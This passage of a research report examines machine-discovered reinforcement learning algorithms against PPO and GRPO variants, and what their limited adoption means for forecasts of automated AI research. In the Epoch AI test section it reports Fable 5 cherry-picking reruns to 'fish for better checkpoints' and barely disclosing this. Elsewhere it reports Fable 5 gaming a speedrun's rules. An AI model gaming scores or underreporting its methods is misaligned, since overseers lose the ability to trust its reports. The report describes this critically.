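On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 146 points means the standard code should win about 70% of its comparisons with DeepSeek's algorithms. The researchers left failed attempts out of these comparisons, so crashes do not explain the gap. DeepSeek was 98 points behind on the problems it could experiment on, so part of the larger gap on hidden problems comes from algorithms that fitted the visible ones too closely.

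Many submissions failed because of syntax errors or because the code assumed that all data had the same dimensions as in the visible problems. The files started empty, but the models could have made a valid submission by writing a textbook algorithm. These open-weight models date from 2025, and stronger models would probably write code that crashes less often. The ratings pool all 14 areas, so they don't show how the proposed algorithms compared with PPO.

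Better instructions also helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote DeepSeek's prompt 30 times based on DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek's rating on hidden problems was 1,067 when every round used a different task and 965 when all 30 used the same one. Some of the failures therefore came from how the researchers set up the agent.

### New algorithms or variants

The starting code strongly influences what a model writes. When DeepSeek began with standard implementations instead of empty files, its rate of valid submissions rose from 75.4% to 92.4% on a set of quick tasks, but its algorithms often stayed close to those implementations.

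Banning standard methods produced the least familiar algorithms, but even these reuse known ideas. The opening prompt in the March 2026 study prohibited cross-entropy methods and imitation learning. CG-FPD still refines its imagined plans with the cross-entropy method, an established way to search for good action sequences, and then trains its policy to imitate the result. The researchers acknowledge that both winners recombine existing mechanisms.

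*RLDISCOVER*'s programs are closer to their originals. All five revised versions of PPO replace the squared error in the value loss with a robust loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. DQN already used a robust loss in 2015. The revised versions also adjust PPO's clip or add related controls on policy change, and they vary λ, the setting that weights later steps in the advantage estimate. *RLDISCOVER* describes some of the combinations and schedules as novel, but not the individual ingredients.

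Most of these results are therefore variants of known algorithms. CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP have the best claim to be new, but they only matched PPO. A variant can still be valuable, as PPO was when it replaced TRPO. A language model's variant could likewise replace PPO, but it would first have to beat PPO given as much tuning, and none of the three 2026 studies included this comparison.

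## What practitioners use in games, robotics and language models

Most engineers start with an algorithm their software library provides. If a learned method had displaced PPO or Adam, popular libraries would probably include it by now.

### What the libraries offer

Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, supports five reinforcement learning libraries. Its *Reinforcement Learning Library Comparison* lists PPO, SAC and A2C for RL-Games, but only PPO and distillation (training one policy to copy another) for RSL-RL. Roboticists also use RSL-RL with the simulators MuJoCo Playground and Genesis, according to *RSL-RL* (2025). Game developers can use RLlib, Ray's general-purpose library. Its documentation page, *Algorithms*, lists PPO first among the methods that learn only from the current policy's experience.

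For language models, TRL was the most downloaded library in a March 2026 comparison, with 3 million downloads a month. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, now marks PPO as experimental. TRL's stable methods are GRPO and RLOO, which both score a model's answer relative to its other answers to the same prompt. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms* lists GRPO as the default in prime-rl. The verl source code includes PPO's clipped loss, which it labels "vanilla", and at least nine alternatives.

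| Library | Main use | Reinforcement learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| RSL-RL | Robots | PPO |
| RL-Games | Robots | PPO, SAC, A2C |
| RLlib | Games and general use | PPO and others |
| TRL | Language models | GRPO and RLOO; PPO and three others marked experimental |
| verl | Language models | PPO, GRPO and many variants |
| prime-rl | Language models | GRPO by default, seven alternatives |

People designed all the methods in the table. None is a learned drift function, a learned optimizer or a discovered rule like Disco103. Adam is also still in use. TRL's default optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam, although some developers have moved to Muon.

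This count shows which methods are easy to run, but not how many people run them. In Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the source of the March comparison, verl had about a thirtieth of TRL's downloads but more stars on GitHub. Another library, torchtune, had 371,000 downloads a month 11 months after its last release. Hugging Face also notes that most deployments are private. A large laboratory or game studio can write its own training code, which no download count would include. The lists are therefore good evidence that learned methods are not a standard option, but weak evidence about what any particular company uses.

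### PPO in current robotics

The PPO that roboticists run has changed since 2017. The training template in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses RSL-RL with 4,096 simulated robots, each taking 24 steps per iteration. PPO makes five passes over the resulting 98,304 records, with four minibatches per pass. It therefore takes 20 Adam steps per iteration, compared with 320 under the robot settings of Schulman and colleagues, though the clip range is still 0.2.

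The template also adjusts the learning rate during training. It divides the rate by 1.5 when the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies exceeds 0.02, and multiplies it by 1.5 when the divergence falls below 0.005. This rule controls how much the policy changes by adjusting the size of Adam's steps, which a learned optimizer might otherwise do. It takes a few lines of code and no meta-training. The published tests of LPO and OPEN used other PPO implementations, so they don't show whether either method would improve on this one.

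### FlashSAC

The most promising alternative to PPO in robotics, FlashSAC (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is also hand-designed. It builds on SAC, whose value network learns from targets that depend on its own predictions, so errors can build up, especially for robots with many joints. FlashSAC limits this by bounding the network's weights, internal signals and gradients. It also uses larger networks than usual, with 2.5 million parameters, and takes only two optimizer steps for every 1,024 new records.

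Each FlashSAC optimizer step uses 2,048 records, so each record is used about four times on average. Under the RSL-RL template, PPO uses each record five times, so FlashSAC's advantage probably doesn't come from using each record more often. FlashSAC's replay buffer holds up to 10 million records from many past policies, while PPO discards its data after every iteration. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, Kim and colleagues found that the buffer covered a much broader range of situations and actions than fresh data from the final policy.

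FlashSAC was tested on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. The comparison most relevant to current robotics used 25 tasks in simulators that run on GPUs, with RSL-RL's PPO as a baseline. On 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO. On ten tasks with humanoids and dexterous hands, it scored clearly higher and learned faster. PPO trained for 200 million steps and FlashSAC for 50 million, which gave PPO about three times as much compute. The baselines also had settings tuned for each task, while FlashSAC used one configuration and changed only the discount factor. Few learned methods have been tested under such demanding conditions.

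Kim and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Both algorithms used the same rewards and the same techniques for moving from simulation to reality:

| Task on the real robot | FlashSAC training time | PPO training time |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing 15 cm stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

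FlashSAC was about nine times as fast on flat ground and five times as fast on stairs. These results come from the algorithm's own developers and cover a single type of robot, so other teams may see smaller gains.

FlashSAC has not yet replaced PPO. Kim and colleagues describe PPO as popular because it is stable and easy to tune, and its inefficient use of data matters little when simulators can generate data quickly. They also acknowledge that methods with replay buffers have not become the default for training robots in simulation. But their results suggest that PPO could become less common as more teams work on humanoids and robot hands.

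### How GRPO removed the value network

PPO has already lost ground in language model training, where the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. In 2024, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains the method. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program or another model gives each answer i a reward Rᵢ. Every token in the answer then gets the same advantage:

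Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one of four answers to a math problem is correct, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, as verl calculates it, is 0.5. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5.

GRPO removes the value network that PPO uses to estimate a separate advantage for each token. This saves a lot of memory, because a language model's value network can be about as large as the policy. But GRPO does not identify which tokens made an answer right or wrong. It also learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. The original version keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip, and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. TRL leaves this penalty out by default because later studies found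 it was not essential.

Several teams have since modified GRPO. AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms* describes many of these methods as versions of one base objective, and users can switch between them by changing a few settings.

| Method | Designers | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek | Compares answers within a group instead of using a value network |
| Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab and university researchers | Stops dividing by the standard deviation and by answer length |
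| DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | Raises the upper clip bound and weights all tokens equally |
| GSPO | Alibaba's Qwen team | Uses one probability ratio for the whole answer |
| CISPO | MiniMax | Caps a token's weight but keeps its gradient |
| SAPO | Alibaba's Qwen team | Replaces the clip with a smooth curve |

Some of these changes concern normalisation, the way an algorithm scales rewards and averages over tokens. The original GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer answer is therefore penalised only a tenth as much, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. DAPO corrects this by averaging over all the tokens in the batch at once. The Dr. GRPO team found that some length bias remained, so they divide by a constant instead.

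Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. In the example with four answers, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25.

GSPO multiplies the ratios of all n tokens in an answer, takes the nth root, and clips the result instead of clipping each token's ratio. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists its clip bounds as 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. An answer of 1,000 tokens can become about 49% more probable before it reaches the upper bound, because 1.0004 to the power of 1,000 is about 1.49.

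### DAPO, SAPO and the curve that LPO found

DAPO keeps PPO's lower clip bound of 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28 to prevent the model's answers from becoming too uniform. A good token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28%, instead of 1.2%, before the incentive to increase it ends.

In 2022, LPO had also extended the incentive for good actions, but by much more than DAPO does. LPO also has rollback for bad actions, while DAPO treats those actions as PPO does.

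SAPO, from 2025, is much closer to the learned function. It multiplies the advantage by

f(r) = (4/τ) · sigmoid( τ(r − 1) )

where τ is 1 for positive advantages and 1.05 for the rest by default. The slope of this objective with respect to r is

A · (1 − tanh²( τ(r − 1)/2 ))

For positive advantages, LPO's closed form, Discovered Policy Optimisation, has the slope A·(1 − tanh²( (r − 1)A/2 )). When A = 1 and τ = 1, the two formulas are identical. They differ for other advantages, as the next table shows. A positive slope raises the probability of an action and a negative one lowers it:

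| Advantage (A) | Ratio (r) | PPO | DAPO | SAPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.36 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | +0.34 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 | +2.10 |

Like the learned function, SAPO gradually weakens the update for good actions, but it does not restrain the update further when advantages are very large. For bad actions, SAPO keeps lowering the probability in cases where Discovered Policy Optimisation raises it again.

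This overlap supports the idea that LPO's search found something useful, since the Qwen team later arrived at the same curve for a very different kind of model. It is unclear whether the designers of DAPO or SAPO knew of the earlier result. Hugging Face's descriptions of the two methods do not mention LPO, and verl's code cites the PPO paper and a 2019 paper on a related clip as the sources of its clipped loss.

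### When the clip hardly matters

Under TRL's default settings, PPO, SAPO and LPO would all produce the same update. The library takes one optimizer step on each batch of answers and then generates new ones, so the policy has not yet changed when TRL computes the gradient, and every probability ratio is 1. A valid drift function is zero and flat at that point, so the choice of function has no effect. TRL's default loss averages over tokens as DAPO does but leaves DAPO's separate upper clipping bound unset.

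DeepSeek took several optimizer steps per batch when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, splitting each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 minibatches. But Hugging Face lists a clip range of 10 for that model, which put the upper bound on the probability ratio at 11 and the lower bound below zero. Since the ratio can't be negative, only the upper bound could matter, and an action's probability would have to grow elevenfold within one iteration to reach it. Clipping, PPO's most distinctive feature, therefore had almost no effect, though DeepSeek still limited policy change somewhat with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model.

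Another reason to limit the ratio is that large training systems often generate answers with one program and train the model with another. In prime-rl, the two programs run at the same time, so the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. Even with identical weights, the two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities. Prime Intellect's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer*, published in July 2026, describes the choice of loss as "more of a systems question" because the loss mainly corrects for these differences.

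Prime Intellect's loss, Importance Policy Optimization, drops the reward signal for any token whose probability has changed by more than 0.1 in absolute terms. If a good token goes from 1% to 2%, PPO's clip removes the incentive to raise its probability further because the ratio is 2, but Prime Intellect's loss keeps the incentive because the change is only 0.01. If a good token goes from 80% to 91%, PPO keeps the incentive because the ratio is about 1.14, while Prime Intellect's loss removes it because the change is 0.11. LPO could not have found this rule, because its network received only the ratio and the advantage. Its search also ran in a simulator without the delays and numerical mismatches that the rule is meant to handle.

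### Public use of learned methods

Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights and code in 2025. Other researchers ran it in three 2026 studies: Luo's, Gaspard's and the study of several agents learning together. They were all studying the rule itself rather than using it as a tool for some other purpose, the way roboticists use PPO.

The PyTorch port shows some interest outside research groups. The developer explains in *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule* that the original code uses JAX, while most work on language models uses PyTorch. The port removes the need for JAX, but its announcement received only one like on Hugging Face's forum.

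The DiscoRL project page presents benchmark results and suggests that automated methods may one day lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. It does not report any use of the rule in Google's products or internal training. Companies have little reason to disclose such use, so the omission is only weak evidence that Google DeepMind doesn't use it.

Short formulas found by automated search have moved closer to practical use than Disco103. Hugging Face's software has offered two as options, the optimizer Lion and the preference-training loss from DiscoPOP, which doesn't replace PPO's objective. A library can add such a formula in a few lines, whereas Disco103 also needs an agent built for it.

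### Why hand-designed successors spread faster

Inertia is a plausible explanation for the slow uptake of learned methods in robotics, where engineers know PPO and don't want to risk a change. It doesn't fit language models, where libraries have adopted new losses quickly. GRPO dates from 2024, and by 2026 it was the default in prime-rl and a stable part of TRL, where PPO had become experimental. SAPO appeared in November 2025 and is already in both TRL and verl. Discovered Policy Optimisation is about as simple as SAPO and has been public since 2022, but neither the table of libraries nor verl's list of named losses includes it.

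Installation effort doesn't explain the absence of Discovered Policy Optimisation either. Prime Intellect's documentation shows how to add PPO's clip to prime-rl as a custom loss function of about 15 lines. That function receives the old and new log probabilities and the advantages, which are all the inputs Discovered Policy Optimisation needs.

A better explanation is that the hand-designed successors solved problems engineers already had. GRPO saves the memory a value network needs, DAPO and Dr. GRPO address answer length, and Prime Intellect's loss addresses delays between two programs. LPO's search, by contrast, optimized for higher returns on a simulated robot. Its result might also help language models, but nobody appears to have published a comparison that would persuade an engineer to switch.

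Library maintainers also consider more than scores. Hugging Face decides whether a method becomes a stable part of TRL by weighing how much people use it against the work of maintaining it. *RSL-RL* explains that robotics researchers often want a compact codebase they can easily modify. PPO and GRPO are much easier than Disco103 to adapt to a project's unusual requirements.

Newer hand-designed methods are therefore displacing PPO in language model training, and FlashSAC may do the same for some robots. Learned methods now have to beat these newer algorithms as well as PPO. They also have less time in which their benefits can justify the compute used to find them. Hugging Face describes language model training moving from PPO to methods without reinforcement learning and then to GRPO, all within a few years.

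## What the record implies for forecasts of automated algorithm discovery

The slow uptake of learned update rules bears on how soon AI systems will improve the methods people use to build them. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that better training algorithms would have to supply most of the compounding in recursive self-improvement, the process in which each AI system helps to build a better successor. Hardware limits the gains from faster code, and the amount people have written limits the gains from more data, but a better objective or update rule helps every later training run. The paper gives Adam and GRPO as examples, and cites learned optimizers and Lion as evidence that machines can do this kind of design.

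"Machines will discover better algorithms" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others:

1. The benchmark forecast: a machine finds an algorithm that beats the hand-designed one on some set of tasks.
2. The transfer forecast: the algorithm keeps its advantage on other tasks, in other people's code and at larger scale.
3. The adoption forecast: people choose the algorithm for work they care about.
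4. The acceleration forecast: AI research speeds up as a result.

The chance that every step happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster might give the benchmark forecast a 90% chance, transfer 50% if that forecast comes true, adoption 30% if transfer happens, and acceleration 30% if adoption happens. The whole chain then has about a 4% chance, even though the first step is very likely.

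The forecast that automated discovery would beat hand-designed algorithms on benchmarks has already come true, with LPO on simulated robots in 2022 and Disco57 on Atari in 2025, though the margin over a well-tuned PPO is still uncertain. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Disco103 did well on three benchmarks it had never seen, while OPEN overfitted and Discovered Policy Optimisation did poorly in its one known port. There is almost no public sign that anyone uses learned rules to build AI systems, so the record provides almost no evidence on whether they can speed up AI development.

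### The case for caution

DiscoRL came five years after Learned Policy Gradient, and Discovered Policy Optimisation has been public for four years without an independent comparison against tuned PPO. The quick uptake of SAPO suggests that the delay comes from these particular learned methods. It is the best evidence against the other possible reading, that new methods normally take this long to go from a benchmark win to practical use.

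The gains also seem to depend on the code in which the search ran. That is a serious defect in a general-purpose algorithm, but perhaps not for a large laboratory, which could run the search inside its own training system and would not need the result to work elsewhere. Whether repeating the search would be worthwhile depends on how often that system changes, which outsiders don't know.

Scoring is the hardest problem to argue away. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two algorithms at the usual 5% significance level, when scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, researchers need roughly

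n = 16σ² / δ²

runs of each algorithm. If σ is 10 points and the new rule is better by 2, that means 400 runs each. At the 32 GPU-seconds that a run took in LPO's search, the comparison costs about 7 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a project that turns real model-development work into tests for AI research agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 hours on H100 GPUs for a single run. With the same noise, the same comparison would take almost 15 million hours.

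The strongest reply is that large runs may be much less noisy. Language model pretraining has a smooth measure of progress called the loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and the loss does not measure it. PPO and competing algorithms are therefore unusually hard to score, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that a search for better pretraining methods would go as slowly.

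But small runs can also underrate improvements that grow with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer as a huge improvement of this kind. A search that scored candidates only in small runs would have underrated the Transformer and might have discarded it.

### The case for optimism

DiscoRL's rule improved when Oh and colleagues added environments, which suggests that repeating the search with even more would improve it further. But only two published results, Disco57 and Disco103, support that trend, and the supply of environments is still a limit, which GREMLIN's random games have only begun to remove.

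Searches also need far less compute than they used to, as the drop from VeLO to Celo2 shows. That makes the benchmark forecast easier to fulfil repeatedly and lets university groups take part. It helps less with transfer, since the savings come partly from using tiny tasks. Someone still has to fund the large runs that would show whether the result helps on the tasks that matter.

The strongest argument for optimism is that language models have improved greatly since o3-mini, whose drift functions already generalised better than LPO's network. If the quality of the proposals was the bottleneck, much stronger models should have removed it by now. Two tests from 2026 provide direct evidence on this.

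### Asking current models for a new training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that is closely related to learned policy optimization. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 times what LPO's search used, and no internet access. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

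On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, the part that followed the rules achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. When scores are noisy, picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that would look like a 15-point gain. An automated search that rewards high scores will produce false discoveries like this unless someone retests every winner with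 new runs. People had to check all of these models' claims by hand.

Newer models did better, but their higher scores don't show that they can discover algorithms. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and the SDPO paper was probably in its training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original paper's results, even when given its text, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck.

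This evidence covers one target method and a handful of attempts. The test is also harder than it looks because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Most human teams trying to invent a training method with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not produce anything as good as SDPO either. A fairer comparison would be the average result of several human teams given the same baseline and budget, but that would be expensive to collect.

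Chi and colleagues' benchmark is broader, with ten research codebases that each use a different kind of training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to rewrite the algorithm, and can test its ideas on a quick approximate measure. The new code then trains a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the model. The original code goes through the same training and scoring. On the benchmark's scale, an uninformative model gets 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1.

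The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. The best of the six systems, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. In 124 attempts the agent made the code worse or produced no usable model.

One task accounts for much of the average. The task is to train a language model to solve puzzles over several turns, and the original code uses GRPO. Six of the 29 configurations (combinations of a model and a reasoning setting) solved essentially every held-out puzzle, compared with 17% for the original. According to Chi and colleagues, the submissions with perfect scores dropped reinforcement learning and instead generated puzzles in bulk, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a sensible choice that a good engineer might also have made, but it works only where a program can compute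 the best move, and it does not improve GRPO. Without this task, the published scores average 0.147. On the task of fine-tuning a model to write code, only two configurations beat the original, solving 13.8% and 12.8% of problems compared with 12.7%.

Of the 263 agent submissions that could be classified, 141 changed only settings such as training length, learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and they scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of attempting them. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions that attempted such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

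Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithm discovery lacked only better proposals. An optimist can still fairly cite the trend and the four-hour limit, which is far less time than a researcher would want. The models in both tests are also no longer the newest.

### Where scoring is cheap and exact

AlphaEvolve is the best example of machine-found algorithms in real use. In this Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper, one result was a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

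A simulator fed with records of real workloads evaluated that formula, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's predictions. Google preferred the formula to a solution based on deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. LPO's network and its closed form differ in the same way.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%. A program can check such a routine's correctness and speed automatically, so testing a candidate takes seconds and doesn't require a full training run. Every step in the chain happened here, including acceleration, but the acceleration was small, with Gemini's training time falling by 1%. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of the routine's own running time, so the routine must have taken up only about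 5% of training time.

Other successes also came on tasks with a clear numerical target. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people used AI models to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a record for training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. As the title indicates, it also exploited loopholes in the rules. A clear numerical target helps a search make progress, but only as far as the number captures what people want.

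Mathematics is the extreme case. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. Once the checker accepts a proof, the theorem needs no second run and holds whatever code a laboratory uses. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker rejects a step with the wrong sign, but a small mistake in a reinforcement learning program may only lower the score, as the indexing error in Luo's port of Disco103 did.

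The proofs are strong evidence that AI can produce original technical ideas, but weaker evidence that it can discover better training algorithms. The claim that a rule beats PPO is statistical and applies to particular tasks, settings and code. A computer could check a theorem about a rule, but the mirror learning theorem, for example, cannot be used to rank drift functions.

### What laboratories report about their own research

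Research could accelerate as forecast even if no machine invents the next PPO. Agents can speed it up by writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and the laboratories' own figures mostly cover this kind of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled many of those problems. But people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

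Success rates have kept rising. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that the mix of tasks had changed, so researchers may just have learned what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

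Only one of these reports mentions where new algorithms come from. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that account is right, machine-assisted discovery has already contributed to a leading model, by a route other than meta-learning. The ideas are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much Codex contributed.

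METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect of AI assistance at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

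Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and an estimate based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if ideas are plentiful but testing them is expensive. In that case, a machine that proposes ten times as many update rules would add much less than ten times the progress.

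The same arithmetic that limited AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini applies to research as a whole. If designing algorithms takes a fraction f of the work and machines do that part k times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / ( (1 − f) + f/k )

If design takes up 25% of research time (f = 25%), even making it instant would speed up research by only a third. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

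Many of the best-known forecasts, including *AI 2027*, extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that those tasks come from benchmarks with clear right answers. An extrapolation for September estimated that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's data on real internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. Naam discusses weaknesses in the comparison, such as the possibility that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. But a gap that large is hard to attribute entirely to such weaknesses, and it resembles the gap between Disco103's benchmark scores and its results in other people's projects.

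### Signs that should change a forecast

Each of these would be visible from outside a laboratory, or would be if companies published what some already measure:

| Observation | Forecast affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| An independent group finds that a learned rule beats equally tuned PPO in several libraries | Transfer | Up |
| The same test finds no difference | Transfer | Down |
| A rule found in small runs keeps its lead in runs 100 times as large | Transfer | Up |
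| A search with several hundred environments does no better than Disco103 on unseen tasks | Transfer | Down |
| A popular library makes a machine-found loss or optimizer its default | Adoption | Up |
| A developer reports a controlled comparison showing that such a rule improved a released model | Adoption and acceleration | Up |
| New models match several unseen human methods in repeats of Epoch AI's test | Benchmark and transfer, for language models | Up |
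| Models keep improving elsewhere but stay near 15% in such repeats | The same | Down |

If TRL or RSL-RL made a learned rule its default, that would be strong evidence that the rule helps, because maintainers have little reason to adopt a method that doesn't. Continued silence from the large companies would be weak evidence against adoption, since they would probably keep a useful rule secret.

The most useful sign of acceleration would combine the share of research and development that AI performs with the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish that share, along with how they allocate their compute. If the share rose from a quarter to three quarters while efficiency still improved about sixfold a year, automation would be replacing human effort without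 speeding up discovery, and forecasters should consider rapid self-improvement less likely. They should consider it more likely if efficiency began to improve much faster without a matching rise in the compute used for experiments, whether or not any of the new algorithms came from meta-learning.
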